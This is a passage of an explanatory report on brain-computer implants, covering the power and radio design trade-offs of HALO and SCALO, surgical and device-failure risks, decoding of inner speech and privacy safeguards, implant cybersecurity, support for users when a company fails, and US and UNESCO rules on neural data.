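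HALO's flexibility has limits too. Its designers chose the accelerators in about 2020, and a new algorithm runs well only if engineers can build it from those parts. Pothukuchi and colleagues found that some tasks without an accelerator ran 10 to 100 times slower on the microcontroller. Running a transformer like the one that now decodes T15's speech would be impractical on it. Columbia Technology Ventures' *Configurable Kalman filtering for brain-computer interfaces* offers a compromise, a low-power circuit that always runs a Kalman filter but lets users configure it. That may be flexible enough for decoding movement, where researchers have used the same basic filter for decades.

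Better radios are a more serious challenge to HALO, because much of its design exists to avoid sending data. Its outside radio uses 9.2 milliwatts to send all 46 million bits a second, or about 200 picojoules per bit. BISC's radio uses 39 picojoules per bit, so it could send the same data with about 1.8 milliwatts. HALO's most demanding compression pipeline uses 5.0 milliwatts, which is more than compression could save with BISC's radio. The seizure pipeline, at 5.88 milliwatts, would also use more power than sending all the data to a processor outside the head. HALO's radio was designed to reach 10 metres, but BISC's needs a relay close to the head, so a patient would have to wear one to get this saving.

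Radios may improve further. *Advancing Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Hasanvand, Khaleghi and Beguet, 2026) proposes an implant that sends data by changing how it reflects a radio wave from a device outside the body. This moves most of the complicated, high-power electronics out of the implant. The target is 32 to 128 million bits a second, enough for HALO's full recording. Purdue University (2026) reports on a receiver that handles 80 million bits a second at 0.67 picojoules per bit, or about 0.05 milliwatts. An implant still needs a transmitter to send its recordings out, but such a receiver might help implants like SCALO's receive data from each other.

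SCALO's designers answer that the radios now safe for use between implants can carry only about a tenth of the data each implant records. They also object to relying on an outside computer because of the delay, the loss of privacy and the need to keep the computer nearby. The delay matters little for speech, but the other two problems affect anyone who uses the implant all day. Seizure control also has to work without outside equipment.

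This argument is hard to settle with simulations. Guy Eichler, who led the *MINDFUL* study, has designed and tested wireless implants, and Columbia University's *Building Smarter Brain-Computer Interfaces* says he found significant differences between computer architects' models and how implants behaved in practice. This could well affect HALO and SCALO, whose power figures come mostly from such models. The two approaches may also be combined in one device. Pothukuchi and colleagues suggest adding other groups' accelerators, including some of Eichler's, to SCALO, which is feasible because each accelerator has its own clock. An implant with a radio like BISC's could use a few accelerators for seizures and send all other data outside the body.

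## What risks do users face, and who protects them?

People who get brain implants face the risks of brain surgery and then depend for years on a device that can break, record private information or carry out the wrong commands. The company that made it can also go out of business. US regulators check the hardware closely but have few rules about what happens to users in that case.

### Surgery and device failure

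The operation can cause bleeding, infection, seizures or a stroke. Trials of communication implants are too small to measure these risks well, so the best guide is deep brain stimulation, which well over 100,000 people have received. Published studies typically report bleeding that causes symptoms in 1% to 2% of patients and infection in a few per cent. The comparison is rough because a deep brain lead goes several centimetres into the brain and a Utah array only about 1.5 millimetres, but an array wired through the skin leaves a permanent opening for bacteria. People with advanced ALS also have weak breathing muscles, which makes a general anaesthetic more dangerous.

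Later operations add to the risk. If each one carries a 3% chance of infection, someone who has an implant and then three battery replacements has a

1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11%

chance of at least one infection. Wireless power avoids the replacements, but other parts still fail. Fluid can seep past the seals and corrode the circuits, and leads can break. Removing a failed implant means another operation, and scar tissue may hold the electrodes so firmly that surgeons prefer to leave them in place. Some implants also rule out MRI scans, a serious drawback for people with neurological disease.

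Volunteers in early trials accept all this "with no promise of direct clinical benefit", according to the National Institute of Mental Health's *From concepts to tools*. The grant pays for a team led from the University of California, Los Angeles, to interview people involved in BCI trials and write a guide to giving participants more say in the research. That could help with problems surgeons and engineers don't see, such as the work a daily session creates for the user's family.

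### Can an implant expose private thoughts?

Most speech BCIs decode what users try to say aloud. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz, Krasa and colleagues tested whether the same electrodes also pick up inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. The four participants, who all had electrodes in the motor cortex, were T15, T17, a woman with ALS (T12) and a woman who had had a stroke (T16).

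The researchers first asked participants to try to say, imagine saying, listen to or read seven short words. A simple classifier identified 72.6% of the words that one participant, T12, imagined speaking and 97.9% of those she tried to say aloud, compared with 14.3% expected by chance. Inner speech produced much the same pattern of brain activity as attempted speech, but weaker.

Three of the participants then imagined whole sentences while a decoder turned them into text in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rate was 14% for T15, 24% for T12 and 33% for T16. With 125,000 words, the rates for T15 and T16 were between 26% and 54%. These error rates are far higher than T15's with attempted speech, but the participants preferred imagining speech to attempting it because it took less effort, so some users may want a device that decodes inner speech.

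In those tests, researchers asked people to imagine particular words. Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that nobody had requested. T12 memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers could decode each arrow's direction from activity in her speech area better than chance. They could not do so when she had to remember only one arrow or copy a drawn line, so the signal probably came from silently naming the directions, not from planning the hand movements. The effect was weaker in T16.

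In another test, T15 and T16 counted coloured shapes on a screen. When the researchers restricted the decoder to number words, the numbers it produced tended to rise as the participants counted. Even with its usual large vocabulary, the decoder produced more numbers during counting than when the participants imagined unrelated sentences. The researchers also asked people to think about things such as a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced more words then than when people tried to clear their minds, but most of its output was gibberish.

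In the study, a decoder trained only on attempted speech did better than chance on inner speech in all three people tested, so a speech BCI could sometimes output words its user meant to keep private. The study does not show that an implant can read arbitrary thoughts, many of which may not take the form of words. The researchers never decoded a complete, intelligible sentence from free thinking, and their best results depended on willing participants who supplied training data.

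Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. The first is to train the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. This works because trying to speak changes the average activity across the electrodes, even in T17, who can move only his eyes. In tests on recordings, the decoder ignored imagined sentences and remained about as accurate on attempted ones, but the researchers have not yet tried it live. The second safeguard, for devices that decode inner speech on purpose, keeps the system locked until the user thinks of a keyword. In live tests with T12, it correctly detected the keyword or its absence in 79 of 80 trials (98.75%).

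Both safeguards control what the decoder outputs but leave the recording unchanged. Anyone with the stored neural data could train a different decoder on it, perhaps years later with better methods. An implant that transmitted only cursor speeds would reveal much less, so the choice of what to send affects privacy as well as power use.

For now, the words users choose to say probably reveal more than their stray thoughts. T15 talks to his family through his implant, and a thief who got a transcript could read those conversations without decoding any brain signals.

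Consumer headsets record far less detail, but they can show when someone is drowsy or asleep. Colorado and California already had laws on neural data, so UN News (2025) overstated the problem when it reported that makers of wearable devices were free to sell such data without restriction. But users elsewhere in the United States often had little protection.

### Interference with the device

A wireless implant sends out recordings and receives settings and software updates. Someone who intercepts the recordings learns about the user, and someone who can send false settings might change how the device stimulates the brain. A malicious update could expose the recordings or alter the stimulation, and a legitimate update can disable the implant if it arrives damaged. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) notes that resetting a disabled brain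 implant may require surgery.

Researchers have already taken control of other medical devices, including an insulin pump in 2011. The NSF grant summary *SCC-LSR* mentions experiments in mice on "brain-jacking", or hijacking an implant. There is no well-documented case of a criminal doing this to a person. An attack on one person's stimulator is more plausible than the future attack Schroder and colleagues warn of, which would steal thoughts and memories from a whole population. That danger is remote because only a few dozen people use communication implants, and decoders produce gibberish from free thought.

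An implant can be open to attack if its software isn't updated, but an update can also make the device fail. In 2017 the FDA approved an update to close a security hole in about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Based on earlier updates, the manufacturer estimated a 0.003% chance that the update would make a pacemaker stop working completely, or about 14 devices if all were updated. Doctors had to weigh this small risk against an attack that might never happen. For implants, Schroder and colleagues recommend updates that need no surgery, checks that the update file is genuine and undamaged, and an automatic return to the previous version if installation fails.

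Two methods do most of the work of protecting a wireless link. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Authentication checks who sent a command and whether anyone has altered it. Sen and colleagues want cryptography to fit within budgets of less than 10 picojoules per bit. If encryption used all 10, the 1,024-channel implant described earlier would need

Raw data: 307.2 million × 10 picojoules ≈ 3.1 milliwatts

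Spike counts: 0.41 million × 10 picojoules ≈ 0.004 milliwatts

The first figure is almost a third of the power available for communication, but the second is negligible.

Authentication usually adds a short code to each message. A 128-bit code would add less than 2% to a set of spike counts. A cursor command is only 32 bits long, so the same code would make it five times as long, though the total would be only 8,000 bits per second. Checking an update's digital signature might take a few millijoules, about what a 35-milliwatt implant uses in a tenth of a second. The device also has to limit repeated login attempts, which an attacker could use to drain the battery.

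Limited power is a weak reason for leaving out encryption, at least in implants that process data before sending it. HALO, one such implant, fits encryption within its power budget. None of the seven other devices in its designers' 2020 survey had encryption, but several were research prototypes and the survey is now old. *Hacker-proofing smart implants*, in Today's Medical Developments, reports that Kaiyuan Yang's group at Rice has demonstrated a security protocol on an implant only millimetres across.

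Deciding who gets access may be harder than supplying the power. Schroder and colleagues recommend separate logins for viewing data and changing settings, and they want patients to be able to reset logins and switch off the wireless connection. Someone who communicates only through the implant could lock themselves out by using these controls. A carer may need access every day, and an emergency doctor may need it without a password.

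*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a review of these threats, concludes that security research lags well behind the devices. Some of the researchers work at an institute for neurosecurity, which gives them an interest in saying this, but there is little sign that they are wrong.

NSF is funding a separate $3.5 million project, led by Kevin Fu of Northeastern University, to close part of the gap. It runs from September 2025 to August 2030. *A $3.5 Million Effort to Secure the Next Generation of Neural Implants* (2025) lists three areas of work: control systems that detect and counter interference as it happens, low-power circuits that detect intrusions from inside the chip, and simulated test environments. The team will also test real implants by causing faults, attacking their remote connections and checking whether they leak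 information. Its partners include hospitals, patients, carers and the device maker Medtronic.

A detector's false alarms could themselves harm patients. If it checked the implant once a second and was wrong once in a million checks, it would raise a false alarm about every 12 days. Switching off a seizure stimulator each time would be dangerous. According to UMass Amherst, its engineer Wayne Burleson is therefore working on "soft degradation", in which a suspect device reduces its services while keeping the patient safe.

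### When a trial or company ends

The best-documented case of lost support is the Argus II, a retinal implant made by the California company Second Sight. A camera on the user's glasses sent images to a processor worn on the body, which controlled 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw patterns of light that helped some of them find doorways or follow a line on the ground. More than 350 people received implants from the company.

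Second Sight stopped making its Argus II eye implant in 2019 to concentrate on a brain implant, then laid off most of its staff in 2020 when money ran short. The journalists Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that users could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts. One man whose processor broke had to find a spare through his own contacts, and another could not get the information his doctors needed before an MRI scan. A woman whose implant had failed years earlier still had it in her eye because removing it seemed riskier than leaving it. The device's FDA approval did not guarantee that anyone would maintain it.

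Losing a device that works can harm a user. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had an implant that warned her of coming seizures in a trial run by the company NeuroVista. When the company ran out of money, she had to have the implant removed, although she and her husband had offered to mortgage their house to keep it. A trial should budget separately for the cost of maintaining implants and the cost of removing them.

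The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, requires sponsors and researchers to arrange, before a trial starts, for participants to keep receiving a treatment after it ends if they still need it and it has proved beneficial and reasonably safe. They can provide it themselves or through a health system or government. The code is not US law. FDA rules require consent forms for risky research to explain whether treatment or compensation is available for injuries, but do not require the sponsor to pay for either.

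There are several proposals for who should pay:

- **The sponsor** could put money in a trust, or buy insurance, before the first operation. Creditors could not take the money if the company failed, but small companies and universities would find trials more expensive.
- **Public funders** could pay for people in trials they supported. This would help university research, but grants usually end long before an implant does.
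- **Health insurers** could cover removal and any maintenance that a doctor considers necessary. They may refuse to maintain a device that regulators have not approved.
- **An industry fund** could collect a fee for every implant and step in when a manufacturer closes. Britain does something similar for package holidays, but there are still very few BCI companies to share the cost.

The sponsor's trust seems the best starting point because it puts the cost on whoever decides to operate. If removal cost $50,000 and basic support cost $5,000 a year for ten years, the sponsor would have to set aside $100,000 per person, or $2 million for a trial of 20 people. These figures are illustrative, but $2 million is about 0.3% of what Neuralink raised in its June 2025 round. A university would probably need the funder to include the money in the grant.

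If a company closes, others can't repair its implants without knowing how they work, even if there is money to pay for repairs. Companies could also deposit their designs and software with a third party, to be released if they close, and use standard connectors and batteries. Another company could then take over.

### What the rules require in late 2026

The FDA puts permanent brain implants in Class III, its highest risk category. To sell one, a company normally needs evidence that it is safe and effective. A trial needs the FDA's permission, an ethics board's approval and the participants' informed consent. A company can get temporary electrodes to market more easily by showing that they are similar to a device already on sale, as Precision did with its film.

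A law passed in 2022 requires companies that apply to sell a connected device to submit a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. The law does not cover applications to start a trial, though the FDA asks trial sponsors for some security information in its guidance. Speech and computer-control implants are still in trials in the United States, so this law does not yet protect their users.

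No federal law deals specifically with neural data. The medical privacy law HIPAA covers data that hospitals and doctors collect, but Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) notes that most data from consumer devices falls outside it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as a company breaking its privacy promises.

Six states have passed laws on neural data. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four laws, which define neural data differently.

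| State | In force | What it covers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Central and peripheral | Only data used to identify someone |
| California | January 2025 | Central and peripheral | Extra protection only when a company uses data to infer characteristics |
| Montana | October 2025 | Central and peripheral | May apply only to companies that handle genetic data |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Central only | Leaves out similar information from heart rate or breathing |
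| Vermont | Rights since May 2026, business duties from January 2028 | Rights law has no definition | Rights law places no duties on companies |
| Delaware | From January 2027 | Neural data as a sensitive category | Usually only companies with data on 10,000 residents |

In Connecticut, companies need opt-in consent to use neural data and must assess the risks every year, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *You Read My Mind*. KFF Health News reports that Colorado and Montana also require express consent and, like California, require companies to let people delete their data.

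The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises rights to mental privacy, freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity. The state's AI advisory council has until 15 January 2027 to propose definitions and further protections. A separate general privacy law sets out companies' duties. Delaware will go further by letting companies sell sensitive data only if the consumer agrees and the sale is strictly necessary for something the consumer requested, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*.

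These laws will protect people with headsets more than people with implants. Neuralink has only 21 users, far below Delaware's threshold and the 3,000 people whose sensitive data would bring a company under Vermont's general law. Vermont does apply its rules on selling health data to smaller companies, and Connecticut's law covers any company that controls sensitive data, according to *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (Spivack and Victory, 2025). But Vermont exempts medical records protected by HIPAA and some research data. Trial participants therefore depend largely on medical privacy rules and the consent form they signed.

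The MIND Act would direct the FTC to study neural data and report within a year. The study would identify gaps in the law, but the bill would impose no new privacy duties on companies. The Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced it in September 2025. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* lists the bill as still with the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

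UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. According to a guide by three national commissions for UNESCO, the agency asks governments to require opt-in consent or another legal basis for collecting neural data, except in life-threatening emergencies. It also asks them to keep workplace use voluntary, rule out performance enhancement for healthy children and set common cybersecurity standards. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, it also asks them to ban marketing to people while they sleep. The Recommendation is not legally binding, and the US government announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. The Recommendation will probably influence the United States through state lawmakers and companies that sell abroad.

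### Does neural data need its own law?

Supporters of special laws for neural data argue that people can choose what to type or say but have much less control over what their brains reveal. Someone who agrees to share a recording today also can't know what a better decoder might find in it later. Such laws are popular with both parties. Colorado's bill passed the House 61 to 1 and the Senate 34 to 0, according to *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, a briefing from the Neurorights Foundation (Collins, 2026).

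Victory questions whether neural data is the right thing to regulate. Heart rate, breathing and browsing history can reveal the same emotions or health problems as a brain recording. A law that covers all nervous system activity could include typing and moving a mouse, but a narrow one may protect almost nothing. Colorado's law applies only to data used for identification, which is rarely why anyone collects neural data. Victory also warns that laws specific to neural data can encourage exaggerated beliefs about mind reading.

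Victory's argument is convincing for consumer headsets. If an employer learns that a worker is depressed, it matters little to the worker whether the information came from an EEG headband or a smartwatch. UNESCO's Recommendation and Delaware's law depend less on deciding which signals count as neural. The Recommendation also covers non-neural data that someone could use to infer a mental state, and Delaware's law protects inferences that reveal sensitive information.

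The case for special rules is stronger for implants. A headset user can take the device off, but T15 would lose his main way of talking if he stopped using his implant. It also records in enough detail that a future decoder might recover things he never meant to say. Lawmakers could limit how long companies keep raw recordings from implants and require fresh consent before anyone trains a new kind of decoder on them. A general privacy law could include those rules without having to define a thought.
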